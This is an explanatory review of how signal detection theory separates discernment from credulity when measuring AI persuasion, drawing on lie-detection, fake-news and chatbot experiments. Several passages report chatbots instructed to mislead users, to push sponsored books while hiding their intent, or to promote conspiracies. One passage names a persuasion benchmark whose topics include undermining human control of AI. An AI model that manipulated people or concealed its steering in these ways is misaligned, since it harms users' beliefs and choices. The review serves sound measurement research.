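# Separating discernment from credulity when measuring how AI changes beliefs

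## Discernment, credulity and the theory that separates them

When a conversation with an AI system changes what a person believes, it may have changed how well they tell true claims from false ones (discernment) or made them readier to accept claims in general, whether true or false (credulity). Researchers can estimate the two separately from a single set of answers by using signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people decide on uncertain evidence. Psychologists have long applied this theory to lies and, more recently, to fake news, but most scores of AI persuasion still combine discernment and credulity.

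Suppose two people each judge 100 claims, half of them true. One believes every claim, and the other tosses a coin each time. The believer gets exactly 50 right and the coin-tosser gets about 50 right, so percentage correct does not distinguish them. Someone who disbelieved every claim would also get 50 right. None of the three has any discernment, but they differ in credulity, because the believer accepts all the true and false claims, the coin-tosser accepts about half of each kind, and the disbeliever accepts none.

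### Two distributions and a threshold

The theory assumes that every claim produces some degree of felt truthfulness in the person who encounters it. True claims feel truer on average, but some truths sound odd and some falsehoods sound right. A graph of felt truthfulness therefore shows two overlapping bell curves, with the curve for true claims further to the right. The person believes claims that feel truer than a certain threshold and does not believe the rest. A falsehood above the threshold really does seem true at the time, so a person who believes it need not be guessing.

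Believing a true claim is a hit, and rejecting it is a miss. Believing a false claim is a false alarm, and rejecting it is a correct rejection. The hit rate, H, is the share of true claims that the person believes, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of false claims that the person believes. These two rates cover all four outcomes, because the miss rate is 1 − H and the correct-rejection rate is 1 − F. In this setup, called claim scoring, the signal is "this claim is true" and the response is "I believe it". The same arithmetic works when the signal is that an AI's advice is right and the response is to follow it.

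The two measures are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z turns a proportion into a distance along a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 0.50 becomes 0, 0.84 becomes about 1, and 0.16 becomes about −1. Spreadsheets and statistical packages have it built in.

Both formulas follow from the picture of the two curves. Suppose felt truthfulness has a mean of 0 for false claims and d′ for true ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for both, and the threshold is at k. F is the share of the false-claim curve above k, so z(F) = −k. H is the share of the true-claim curve above k, so z(H) = d′ − k. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) leaves d′, the distance between the curves, which measures discernment. Averaging the two and reversing the sign gives k − d′/2, the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the curves. This is the criterion,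 c, which measures response bias. It is negative when the threshold is low and the person leans towards belief, and positive when they lean towards rejection.

For example, a reader sees 40 headlines, 20 true and 20 false, and believes 16 of the true ones and 6 of the false ones. That makes H = 0.80 and F = 0.30, with z values of 0.842 and −0.524. Discernment is 0.842 + 0.524 = 1.37, and c is −(0.842 − 0.524)/2 = −0.16, a slight lean towards belief. Later, in a more trusting mood, the same reader judges another 40 headlines and believes 19 of the true ones and 12 of the false ones.

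| | True headlines believed | False headlines believed | Percent correct | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 75% | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| Second test | 19 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 67.5% | 1.39 | −0.95 |

The drop in percent correct makes the reader look worse at telling true from false, but by d′ that ability is unchanged (a difference of 0.02 means nothing with so few headlines) and only the threshold has shifted.

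Rates of exactly 0 or 1 make z infinite. The usual correction replaces a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N) and a rate of 0 with 1/(2N), where N is the number of claims used to calculate the rate. It gives the person who believed all 100 claims H = F = 0.99, so d′ = 0 and c = −2.33. The coin-tosser, with both rates at about 0.50, has d′ = 0 and c = 0.

If a person's discernment stays fixed while their threshold moves from strict to lax, H and F rise together. Plotting H on the vertical axis against F on the horizontal axis gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve is a diagonal line when the person has no discernment, and it bows further towards the top left corner as discernment increases. The area under the curve (AUC) therefore measures discernment without depending on any one threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen true claim feels truer to the person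 than a randomly chosen false one. This probability is 0.5 for someone with no discernment and about 0.83 for the reader in the example.

The main assumptions behind the formulas are that the two curves are bell-shaped and equally wide. Researchers can check these by asking for confidence ratings, which yield several points on the ROC curve instead of one. Percent correct also relies on assumptions. It fits a different model, in which a person either detects that a claim is false or does not, with nothing in between.

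A fall in c shows that a person has become readier to believe claims, but not whether they lowered their threshold or whether all claims came to seem more plausible to them. Because c is the distance between the threshold and the midpoint of the curves, lowering the threshold produces the same data as making every claim, true or false, feel truer by the same amount.

### Lie detection and the truth bias

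In 1860 Gustav Fechner treated judgements as noisy measurements to explain why people who lift two nearly equal weights sometimes pick the lighter one as the heavier. Radar operators in the 1940s faced a similar problem, because a blip on the receiver might be an aircraft or noise. An operator who reported every blip would never miss an aircraft but would also report noise. The "receiver" in the ROC curve's name comes from that work. Psychologists applied the mathematics to perception in the 1950s, and it later spread to the study of memory, medical diagnosis and eyewitness testimony.

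Eyewitness research shows what can go wrong without signal detection theory. In *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, Batailler, Brannon and colleagues (2022) describe how some researchers came to favour police line-ups that present one face at a time, because witnesses then picked out fewer innocent people. Signal detection analyses attributed the drop to a stricter threshold, meaning that witnesses had become more reluctant to identify anybody. Their discernment was, if anything, slightly worse.

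There is much more data on lie detection. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying, in real time and with no polygraph or training. In a typical study, 41 judges each heard or watched 16 short messages, usually half of them lies. Judges were right about 54% of the time. In the 207 groups of judges for which accuracy on truths and lies could be calculated separately, people correctly classified 61.34% of the truths and 47.55% of the lies.

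With truth as the signal, H is 0.6134 and F is 1 − 0.4755 = 0.5245. The z values are 0.288 and 0.061, so d′ is about 0.23 and c is about −0.17. These are new calculations from the pooled rates. The abstract gives the rates as 61% and 47%, which would yield 0.20 and −0.18, so rounding matters when d′ is this small. Bond and DePaulo computed d′ within each group of judges and found a mean of 0.24 and a median of 0.22, close to the pooled estimate. A d′ of 0.23 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.56, which means a randomly chosen truth sounds more honest than a randomly chosen lie about 56% of the time.

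People barely detect lies, then, but their average advantage looks more substantial when compared with the spread among judges. Bond and DePaulo made that comparison and got an effect of about 0.40, larger than about 60% of the effects in a big compilation of social psychology research. This is consistent with a tiny average advantage because judges differ so little from one another in this skill.

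The negative c is the truth bias. The communication researcher Timothy Levine defines this as the tendency to believe or presume that another person's communication is honest, regardless of whether it is, and credits the term to McCornack and Parks (1986). Levine measures it as the share of all messages that people judge honest. In Bond and DePaulo's data that share averaged about 57%, although only about half of the messages were honest. The bias, rather than any special talent for recognising honesty, explains why people do better on truths than on lies. They say "true" more often, and that answer is right whenever the message is true.

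Bond and DePaulo's figures also suggest that judges' threshold for calling a message true varies much more than their ability to tell truths from lies. Across the 207 groups, the better the judges did on lies, the worse they did on truths (a correlation of −0.53), as expected if some groups were more suspicious than others. In studies where speakers had a special reason to want to be believed, judges called 53.4% of messages true, against 57.2% in studies where they had none, but the share of correct judgements was almost the same, at 53.9% and 53.4%. Speakers who badly want to be believed seem to look nervous whether or not they are lying. However, experiments that varied motivation directly found that lies by motivated speakers were a little easier to spot.

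People may lean towards belief because it is usually correct. Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, relate people's generally low threshold for belief to the fact that most of the information they meet is true. How often belief is correct depends on the base rate, meaning the share of claims that are true. If 90% of statements were honest and people kept the hit and false-alarm rates of these experiments, they would be right about 60% of the time (0.9 × 0.6134 + 0.1 × 0.4755), whereas somebody who believed everything would be right 90% of the time. A lean towards belief that lowers accuracy in a laboratory where half the messages are false may, if anything, be too weak for ordinary life.

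Bond and DePaulo offer a different, moral explanation. People excuse their own small lies but regard other people's lies as a serious failing. They imagine a liar as someone tormented by guilt, an image that most actual liars don't fit because they show no torment. Calling a statement a lie also means calling the speaker a liar, which people avoid doing without good cause. The two explanations are compatible, but they lead to different expectations about written claims from a source with no face and no feelings to hurt. If reluctance to accuse explains much of the lean towards belief, that lean should be smaller for such claims.

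### Fake news and myside bias

Misinformation researchers adopted signal detection theory rather late, and its first effect was to reopen a dispute that had looked settled. Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had asked people to rate the accuracy of real and fake political headlines and to take the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of problems whose obvious answers are wrong. People who did well on the test were better at telling real headlines from fake ones, whether or not the headlines suited their politics. Pennycook and Rand concluded in 2019 that people fall for fake news more through lazy thinking than through partisan bias.

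Batailler and colleagues reanalysed the data, from about 3,400 people across two studies, and computed d′ and c for each person, once for politically congenial headlines and once for uncongenial ones. More reflective people tended to have higher d′, as Pennycook and Rand had said. Political fit showed up mainly in c: people set a lower threshold for headlines that favoured their side, and more reflective people were no less prone to this. On this analysis, the laziness and bias explanations are compatible, because laziness affects d′ and bias mainly affects c. A study that measures only discernment therefore cannot rule out a bias in the threshold.

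The same reanalysis covered two experiments on repetition. People who had already seen a headline became more willing to call it true, whether or not it was, so c fell. Discernment also fell, but only very slightly and in only one of the two experiments. These findings are tentative because each study used few headlines and most of the effects were small by the usual conventions. Only the effect of political fit on the threshold approached medium size.

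That effect is an example of myside bias, the tendency to accept claims that fit one's own views more readily than claims that do not, whether or not they are true. In signal detection terms, it is a difference between two thresholds, and it can be large even when discernment is the same for both kinds of claim. In *Debunking Three Myths About Misinformation*, Gawronski, Nahon and Ng (2025) imagine a reader who believes 90% of true claims and 50% of false ones when the claims suit the reader's politics, but 50% of true claims and 10% of false ones when they do not. These figures give a gap of 40 percentage points between true and false claims and a d′ of 1.28 in both cases, but c is −0.64 for the congenial claims and +0.64 for the uncongenial ones.

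Their article draws three conclusions from the wider literature. People are quite good at discerning true information from false. Partisan bias in these judgements is pervasive and strong. And people's reluctance to believe uncongenial truths is a much bigger problem than their willingness to believe congenial falsehoods.

The first of these holds for direct questions about truth but should not be extended to other questions. When people decide whether to share a claim online, their choices separate true from false hardly better than chance, perhaps because they are not thinking about truth. Gawronski, Nahon and Ng also cite an average gap of 2.9 standard deviations between ratings of real and fake news, far above what the largest meta-analysis has since found. It is therefore safer to describe people's discernment as "fairly good" than as "very good".

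The evidence for myside bias is stronger. Bertram Gawronski co-authored this article, the reanalysis by Batailler and colleagues, and the paper by Hubeny and colleagues, but some of the evidence comes from outside his research group. *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach*, a registered report on statements by politicians, found that political agreement raised people's overall readiness to believe (effect size about 0.66) much more than their discernment (about 0.08).

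Hubeny and colleagues describe two accounts of myside bias. In the first, people protect cherished beliefs because it feels good to have them affirmed and bad to have them threatened. In the second, people weigh new claims against what they already believe, as Bayes's rule requires, so someone with strong prior beliefs will sensibly demand more of a claim that contradicts them. A difference in thresholds is consistent with both accounts, so it doesn't show whether myside bias is a fault. In this literature, "bias" means only that people favor claims that fit their beliefs, whether or not doing so is reasonable.

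### Why people doubt headlines but believe speakers

*Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) is the best overview of news judgements. It combines 303 effects from 67 articles, with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People rated true news as more accurate than fact-checked false news by 1.12 standard deviations. Their errors were slightly larger on true news than on false news, by 0.32 standard deviations, which Pfänder and Altay call a skepticism bias. On a scale from 0 to 1, people rated true headlines 0.60 on average and false ones 0.36. Their ratings were therefore 0.40 too low for true headlines and 0.36 too high for false ones.

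These figures come from average ratings, not d′ and c, and average ratings have their own faults as a measure of discernment. But Pfänder and Altay had individual answers for 22 of the articles, and there d′ and c gave the same main results. About 80% of people in that subset showed some discernment, but only 59% leaned towards doubt, while 35% leaned the other way.

So judges in lie-detection studies find it hard to tell true from false and lean towards belief, while readers in news studies tell them apart fairly well and lean towards doubt. The difference in discernment is not very surprising, because a liar's face and voice give few clues, whereas a false headline is often sensational or implausible, and readers can check it against what they know. The difference in lean is more interesting and has several possible explanations.

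Trust is one of them. Pfänder and Altay point out that people may presume honesty in conversation because conversation is mostly honest, while trust in news and journalists is low in much of the world. Presentation also matters. The lean towards doubt was 0.23 standard deviations in studies that showed only a headline, and about 0.33 larger in studies that added a picture and an opening sentence, as a social media post would. The lean also depended a good deal on politics. It was +0.58 for headlines that went against participants' politics and −0.20 for headlines that suited them, which is slightly towards belief but not reliably different from zero.

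Pfänder and Altay read this last pair of numbers as direct support for the view that rejecting uncongenial truths is the larger error. The gap of 0.78 between the two numbers is solid, but their position relative to zero is less certain because it depends on which headlines the researchers chose. Nearly all of these studies took their false headlines from fact-checking sites such as Snopes and PolitiFact, and falsehoods that fact-checkers pick up may well be easier to reject than average ones. Three papers avoided this by automatically collecting headlines from news outlets as they appeared. Their 10,170 participants, all in the United States, showed less discernment than the overall average and leaned towards belief.

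Changing the headlines was therefore enough to reverse the sign. The value of c in any one study is specific to its participants, claims and format, so it is a poor guide to how credulous those people are in general. Comparisons are more reliable when the claims stay the same and something else varies, such as the reader's politics, an earlier encounter with the headline, or an intervening conversation with an AI.

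## Checking what a persuasion score can show

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure how strongly people agree with a statement before and after they talk to a language model instructed to change their minds. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, describe this as the typical approach. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, say the same of research on using AI to counter false beliefs. The result is usually a single number. Whether it can separate discernment from credulity depends on what the AI argued for and which answers the researchers reported separately.

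### Average shifts and compliance rates

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measured average shifts in belief in nine experiments with 10,101 participants in the US, the UK and India. Participants rated their belief about a question of public policy, finance or health on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then chatted with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had instructions to argue for one side, while others read information cards that also favoured one side. Everyone then rated their belief again. Comparing the groups shows how much more a conversation moves people than one-sided reading does.

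However, the scale does not record which side is correct. An average shift of 10 points towards the AI's side could mean a shift of 20 points when the AI argues for something true and none when it argues for something false, or 10 points in both cases. Google DeepMind (2026) uses these evaluations as the foundation for testing its models for harmful manipulation. Total influence is a reasonable measure for that purpose, but it doesn't show how well people resisted bad arguments.

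A compliance rate is the share of answers that match the one the persuader promoted. In Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions while a persuader in a chat window steered them towards the right or wrong answer. They chose the persuader's answer on 67.5% of questions when the persuader was the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and on 59.9% when it was a human who earned money for succeeding.

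These rates include people who would have given the same answer anyway. Quiz takers who worked alone were right 70.2% of the time, so a persuader who wrote nothing would have "won" about 70% of the time when arguing for the right answer and about 30% when arguing for the wrong one. These average 50%, so the score for no influence is 50% rather than zero. Separating the two rates does not remove the effect of prior knowledge, because rates of 70% and 30% give a d′ of about 1.06 even when the persuader has no influence.

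Compliance rates would be ambiguous even if everyone initially disagreed with the chatbot. Imagine two chatbots that each hold 200 conversations with people who initially disagree with them, arguing for the right answer in 100 and the wrong answer in the other 100. Chatbot A persuades the other person in 90 of the conversations where it is right and 30 of those where it is wrong. For chatbot B, the figures are 65 and 55. Both have a compliance rate of 60% (120 out of 200).

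Advice scoring separates discernment from credulity by treating "the AI is right" as the signal and "I side with the AI" as the response. For Chatbot A, the hit rate of 0.90 and false-alarm rate of 0.30 have z values of 1.28 and −0.52. For Chatbot B, the rates of 0.65 and 0.55 have z values of 0.39 and 0.13.

| | Wins when right | Wins when wrong | Compliance | Users who end up right | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
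| Chatbot A | 90% | 30% | 60% | 80% | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| Chatbot B | 65% | 55% | 60% | 55% | 0.26 | −0.26 |

Half the users had the right answer before talking to either chatbot. Chatbot A's users mostly took good advice and rejected bad advice, and 80% of them finished with the right answer. Chatbot B's users followed good and bad advice almost equally often, and their accuracy improved very little. The compliance rates are equal but the values of c differ slightly, because c is an average of z values, not of percentages.

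Compliance also depends on how often the chatbot is right. If both chatbots were right nine times out of ten, and people reacted to right and wrong advice just as before, they would follow Chatbot A's advice 84% of the time and Chatbot B's 64%. If both were right only one time in ten, they would follow A's advice 36% of the time and B's 56%. The ranking reverses without any change in how persuasive each chatbot is when it is right or when it is wrong.

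Liu and colleagues split the rate by right and wrong answers. Their overall gap of 7.6 percentage points between Claude and the human persuaders averages a 3.5-point gap on right answers and a 10.3-point gap on wrong answers.

### Belief switches, belief shifts and an AI that is always right

Somebody who goes from 60% to 90% sure has changed their belief, but a score that counts only final answers misses this. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, therefore used two scores. Their 304 participants moved a slider between 0% and 100% to show how likely a factual claim was to be true, or how far they agreed with an opinion, before and after reading an AI's response. The slider could not rest at 50%, so everyone had to take a side. Subtracting 50 from each answer gives an initial belief, x₁, and a later belief, x₂, which are positive for people who accept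 the statement and negative for people who reject it. If a is 1 when the AI supports the statement and −1 when it opposes it, the scores are:

belief switch = 1 if x₁ · x₂ < 0, otherwise 0

belief shift = a · (x₂ − x₁)

If the AI supports a claim, a person whose confidence in it rises from 40% to 70% has a switch of 1 and a shift of +30, while a person who goes from 60% to 90% has a switch of 0 and the same shift. Together, the scores distinguish changing one's mind from growing more certain. The switch score alone doesn't show the direction of the change, because a person who abandons the AI's side also scores 1. People moved away from the AI's side in 19.3% of responses, though some of them had misread which side it was on.

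These scores have no standard names. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), which tests how easily language models are persuaded, uses "belief shift" for a reversed answer, which Wu and colleagues call a switch. Two papers that both report belief shifts may therefore have measured different things.

Neither score accounts for truth. Even a score that did could not have separated discernment from credulity in the experiment by Wu and colleagues, because the AI always gave the correct answer in the fact-checking task. The results therefore show how often people sided with the AI when it was right (the hit rate), but not when it was wrong (the false-alarm rate). Agreement with the AI, which in this task equals accuracy, rose from 63.3% to 80.0%. On opinions, which have no correct answer to recognise, agreement rose from 50.0% to 65.2%. Because the two rises are so similar (16.7 and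 15.2 points), the gain in accuracy might mostly reflect a readiness to go along with the AI. It might also come from recognising good evidence, and the experiment would have needed some incorrect AI responses to distinguish the two. Wu and colleagues kept the AI correct to isolate the effects of detail and confident wording, and the design suits that question.

### Counting attempts to persuade

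Some benchmarks measure attempts to persuade rather than anyone's beliefs. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Attempt to Persuade Eval, which records how often a language model tries to persuade a simulated user. The user, also a language model, starts out nearly sure that a statement is false. An evaluator model labels each of the persuader's messages as an attempt or not, and a separate tool identifies refusals. The 600 statements cover harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, undermining human control of AI, and plainly harmful acts such as torture. On a sample of messages, the evaluator agreed with the majority of three human labellers 84% of the time. The software can also track the simulated user's belief, but the published results do not include this.

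The benchmark shows which causes a model will argue for. When Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics, whereas Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. Measuring attempts is a useful way to check a model's safeguards, because researchers can't ethically try to recruit real people to terrorism and because an attempt that fails on one person may succeed on another.

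If a score counts persuasion attempts, a model that tried to persuade in every conversation and never convinced anybody would get the highest possible score. Akbulut and colleagues measured both attempts and effects, and found that how often a model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how far it changed people's beliefs or behaviour. A count of attempts therefore does not measure the discernment or credulity of the people the model talks to.

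### Questions with no agreed truth

Researchers often test persuasion on questions of policy or value, which have no agreed answer. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled twelve comparisons between language models and human persuaders, from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The outcomes included attitude change, support for a policy, intention to act, and perceived message effectiveness (people's own rating of how convincing a message is). Only one of the twelve comparisons, the quiz by Liu and colleagues, used questions with right and wrong answers.

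The pooled difference between language models and humans was close to zero (0.02 standard deviations). This is evidence about their overall influence, but it does not show that they are equally good at convincing people of falsehoods, because most of the pooled studies could not have detected such a difference.

When a question has no agreed correct answer, there are no hits or false alarms, so d′ and c are undefined. Researchers can still vary which side the AI takes, as Wu and colleagues did with opinions. If people move towards the AI whether it argues for or against a policy, they may be credulous, or they may be responding to good arguments, since most policy questions have good arguments on both sides.

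### Tests with false claims only

Even when researchers agree on which claims are true, they sometimes test belief in only true claims or only false ones. Many misinformation studies ask only about false claims and count any fall in belief as success. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, point out that people may believe few false claims because they believe few claims of any kind.

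Suppose a course in media literacy reduces belief in false claims from 40% to 30%. If belief in true claims stays at 70%, discernment has improved. If belief in true claims also falls by 10 points, to 60%, then d′ stays at 0.78 and only c changes, from −0.14 to +0.14. A test that uses only false claims gives the same result in both cases. The difference matters outside the laboratory, where most claims are true. If 950 of 1,000 claims are true, a course that lowered belief in everything by 10 points would prevent 5 false beliefs and 95 true ones. Guay and colleagues warn that such interventions may do more harm than good, and that rejecting a truth often amounts to believing a falsehood. For instance, a person who disbelieves that a vaccine works may well believe that it doesn't.

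The same gap appears in tests of people's ability to spot manipulation. In one experiment, some participants watched a video about a manipulative technique, and then all of them tried to name the technique in a statement that used it. Those who had seen the video did better, but the test included no statements free of manipulation, so we can't tell whether some viewers had begun to see manipulation everywhere.

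Experiments in which a chatbot argues people out of conspiracy theories are ambiguous in two ways. All the claims discussed are assumed to be false, so a fall in belief might reflect general doubt. The chatbot also always argues for the correct view, so the fall might equally reflect a general readiness to believe chatbots. The average shift is the same whether people have become less credulous about claims or more credulous about AI.

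### Why subtracting average ratings does not separate them

*Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* (Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke, 2023) shows that the average rating of true claims minus the average rating of false ones can change when people simply become more doubtful. Subtracting the averages would correct for general doubt only if doubt lowered both by the same amount.

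Ratings depend on habits as well as judgements. When Philip Higham moved from Canada to Britain, he found that his usual average essay mark of about 70% was far too generous by local standards, so he re-marked the essays, lowering the average to about 62%. He thought the essays were as good as before, but he now required a better essay for each mark.

A seven-point scale works in the same way. To use it, a person needs six thresholds of felt truthfulness, the first separating a rating of 1 from a rating of 2, and so on up to 7. A claim rated 5 has passed four of these thresholds, so a person's average rating equals 1 plus the shares of claims that pass each threshold. Subtracting the average for false claims from the average for true ones therefore gives

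difference score = (H₁ − F₁) + (H₂ − F₂) + … + (H₆ − F₆)

where H and F are the hit and false-alarm rates at each threshold. The trouble is that H − F depends on where the threshold lies. If the curves for true and false claims are one standard deviation apart (d′ = 1), the gap between H and F is 38 percentage points for a threshold halfway between them. It shrinks to 34 points when the threshold is half a standard deviation from the midpoint, 14 points at one and a half, and 2 points at two and a half. A person whose thresholds all sit near the middle gets a large difference score, and a person who spreads them out gets a small one.

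Higham and colleagues worked through three cases, all with a d′ of 1. The threshold positions and individual AUC values below are newly calculated and reproduce their published averages and AUC range.

| Use of the scale | Thresholds, in standard deviations from the midpoint | Average for true news | Average for false news | Difference score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven ratings, evenly spaced | −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 | 4.499 | 3.501 | 0.997 | 0.743 |
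| Mostly low ratings | 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 | 2.748 | 1.564 | 1.184 | 0.724 |
| Mostly 1s and 7s | −0.5, −0.3, −0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 | 5.090 | 2.910 | 2.180 | 0.738 |

Discernment is the same in every row, but the difference score more than doubles. AUC varies by only 0.019, and it varies at all because the straight lines joining the points on the ROC curve cut off slightly more area in some rows than in others. The area under the smooth curve is 0.760 in every row.

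The largest jump, between the first row and the last, comes from people using the ends of the scale more, with no lean towards belief or doubt. This is a particular risk in studies of AI, since talking to a confident chatbot may well push people towards the ends. In the fact-checking task of Wu and colleagues, ratings clustered more at the extremes after people had read the AI's response. In a study that used both true and false claims, a change like that could raise the difference score without any gain in discernment.

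Higham and colleagues also found the problem in published data. In one experiment, about 1,200 people rated social media posts before and after playing *Bad News*, an online game meant to protect players against misinformation. Ratings fell for both real and fake posts but fell further for fake ones, and the original researchers concluded that discernment had improved. Higham and colleagues reanalysed the data and found an AUC of 0.82 before the game and 0.83 after it, a difference well within chance, and a clear shift towards doubt. Each person rated too few posts to give a precise individual AUC, but the average across all players is precise enough to rule out all but a tiny improvement.

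### When a difference score is the right measure

Guay and colleagues still recommend the difference score. They argue that people's beliefs should be as accurate as possible, so an intervention works if it raises belief in true claims relative to false ones. They then advise looking at true and false claims separately, because an intervention that makes people believe more of everything can have the same effect on the difference as one that makes them believe less of everything. They also ask researchers to state before the experiment how much a true belief is worth compared with avoiding a false one, because plain subtraction counts the two equally.

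Difference scores also stay in units of belief. A health department may want to know how many more people will believe a true warning and how many fewer will believe a rumour, and it can't learn that from a change of 0.3 in d′. For yes-or-no answers, if half the claims are true, H − F equals twice the proportion correct, minus 1. When the headline reader became more trusting, H − F fell from 50 to 35 points although d′ stayed the same. Whatever its cause, that fall matters to anyone who cares about the reader's beliefs.

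So the defence holds when the responses are the outcome of interest, and when the mix of true and false claims and the harm from each kind of error match the situation the policy-maker has in mind. Acceptance rates meet the first condition, and so do probabilities people would bet on, because moving such a probability from 70% to 95% is a real change of belief. Ratings on a seven-point reliability scale generally don't, because someone who switches from 5s to 7s may believe exactly what they believed before. The defence also fails when researchers use a difference score to claim that people have become better at telling true from false, because a shift in thresholds can change the score without any change in discernment.

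The papers disagree less than their titles suggest. In *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*, Gawronski, Nahon and Ng agree with Guay and colleagues that studies should test both true and false claims, but they measure the results with d′ and c. They also recommend varying whether claims fit people's existing views, so that researchers can see whether an intervention changes myside bias. If a study with yes-or-no answers reports H and F, readers can calculate H − F, d′ and c.

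### A checklist for reading a persuasion result

1. **Did people judge both true and false claims?** If all the claims were false, a fall in belief may be general doubt. If the questions had no agreed answer, the score measures influence only.
2. **Did the AI argue for the right answer on some occasions and the wrong answer on others?** Jones and colleagues, for example, varied whether the AI was right in all, half or none of its first four conversations with a participant. An AI that is always right gives a hit rate without a false-alarm rate, and one that is always wrong gives the reverse.
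3. **Do the researchers report both acceptance rates?** An overall compliance rate or average shift is not enough. For ratings, look for an AUC or for the share of true and false claims that received each rating.
4. **What did people believe without the AI?** Answers from before the conversation, or from a group that worked alone, show how much of the result was there already.

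## Designing a study that can separate the two

Researchers can rarely repair these gaps once an experiment is over. For example, no analysis can recover a false-alarm rate from a study in which the AI was always right. The decisions below therefore belong in the plan, and most also belong in a preregistration, a public record of the design and analysis filed before data collection.

### Choosing the signal

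*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) separates two judgements that people make at once when they work with an AI, judging the case ("Is this a match?") and judging the advice ("Should I trust this output?"). Claim scoring measures how well people judge the case, and advice scoring measures how well they judge the advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) use advice scoring in *Beyond AI advice*, so their negative c means that people leaned towards accepting what the AI recommended.

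The same behaviour can look different under the two schemes. Suppose a person, without help, believes 70% of true claims and 30% of false ones. An AI then argues for or against each claim. Its argument shifts how true the claim seems to this person by half a standard deviation in the direction it argues, whether the AI is right or wrong.

| | AI argues for the claim | No AI | AI argues against the claim |
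|---|---|---|---|
| True claims believed | 85% | 70% | 51% |
| False claims believed | 49% | 30% | 15% |

An AI that always misleads argues against every truth and for every falsehood, so the person ends up believing 51% of the true claims and 49% of the false ones. Under claim scoring, d′ drops from 1.05 to 0.05 while c stays at zero. The person seems to have lost the ability to tell true from false without becoming more credulous.

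Under advice scoring, a study can measure only the false-alarm rate if the AI is never right. This rate rises from 30%, the share of claims the person would have got wrong anyway, to 49%, which looks like credulity towards the AI. Adding occasions when the AI is right gives a hit rate of 85%. With the false-alarm rate at 49%, d′ is still 1.05 but c has moved from 0 to −0.50, which supports that reading.

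Both descriptions are correct. The person's beliefs no longer separate true from false because the person gives the AI more weight whether or not it is right. But a researcher who chose between the schemes after seeing the data could report either that AI destroys discernment or that AI leaves it intact. Researchers should therefore specify the signal in the preregistration. They should also specify its direction, because treating falsehood as the signal and disbelief as the response leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c.

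The signal also determines the form of the questions. Jones and colleagues and Liu and colleagues used questions with two possible answers, which suit advice scoring. These questions can't show credulity towards claims, because nobody can pick both answers. Single statements that people accept or reject work for both scoring schemes. The rating scale has to match the signal too. Researchers testing the game *Bad News* asked how reliable each post was. Those testing a similar game, *Go Viral!*, asked how manipulative each post was, which is a different question because a reader can think a post is manipulative and still believe it.

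Ratings of manipulation can be treated the same way, with the source's attempt to steer people as a third signal and a person's judgment that it is trying to steer them as the response. This is useful where no answer is true or false, as in shopping. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. When a chatbot was instructed to push the sponsored titles, 22.3% of shoppers reported noticing any bias. The figure was 14.6% when the chatbot was also instructed to hide its intent.

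These hit rates have no clean false-alarm rate to compare them with, because every version of the shop promoted the sponsored books in some way, if only by listing them first. If 20% of shoppers would suspect even a neutral assistant, a hit rate of 22.3% would mean almost no discernment. If none would, the same rate would mean some discernment and a strong reluctance to accuse the assistant. A study of steering therefore needs some conversations in which the AI does not favour any option.

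Noticing that a source is often wrong is also different from noticing that it is steering people. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants could tell roughly how often their advisor had been wrong. But when asked to explain its mistakes, they rated accidents and instructions to mislead almost equally, at 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7 for the advisor that had misled them in all of its first four conversations. *Misleading But Not Fake* (Maertens, Said and colleagues, 2023) likewise uses separate tests for recognising manipulation and recognising falsehood.

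### Deciding what counts as true

An argument's supporting statements can be true even when its conclusion is false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, call the accuracy of the statements local truth and the accuracy of the conclusion global truth. In their experiments, people discussed a conspiracy theory with a language model, and even a model instructed to use only accurate arguments could make a false theory somewhat more believable. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, describe work on the opposite mismatch, in which AI systems give a correct prediction with an incorrect explanation.

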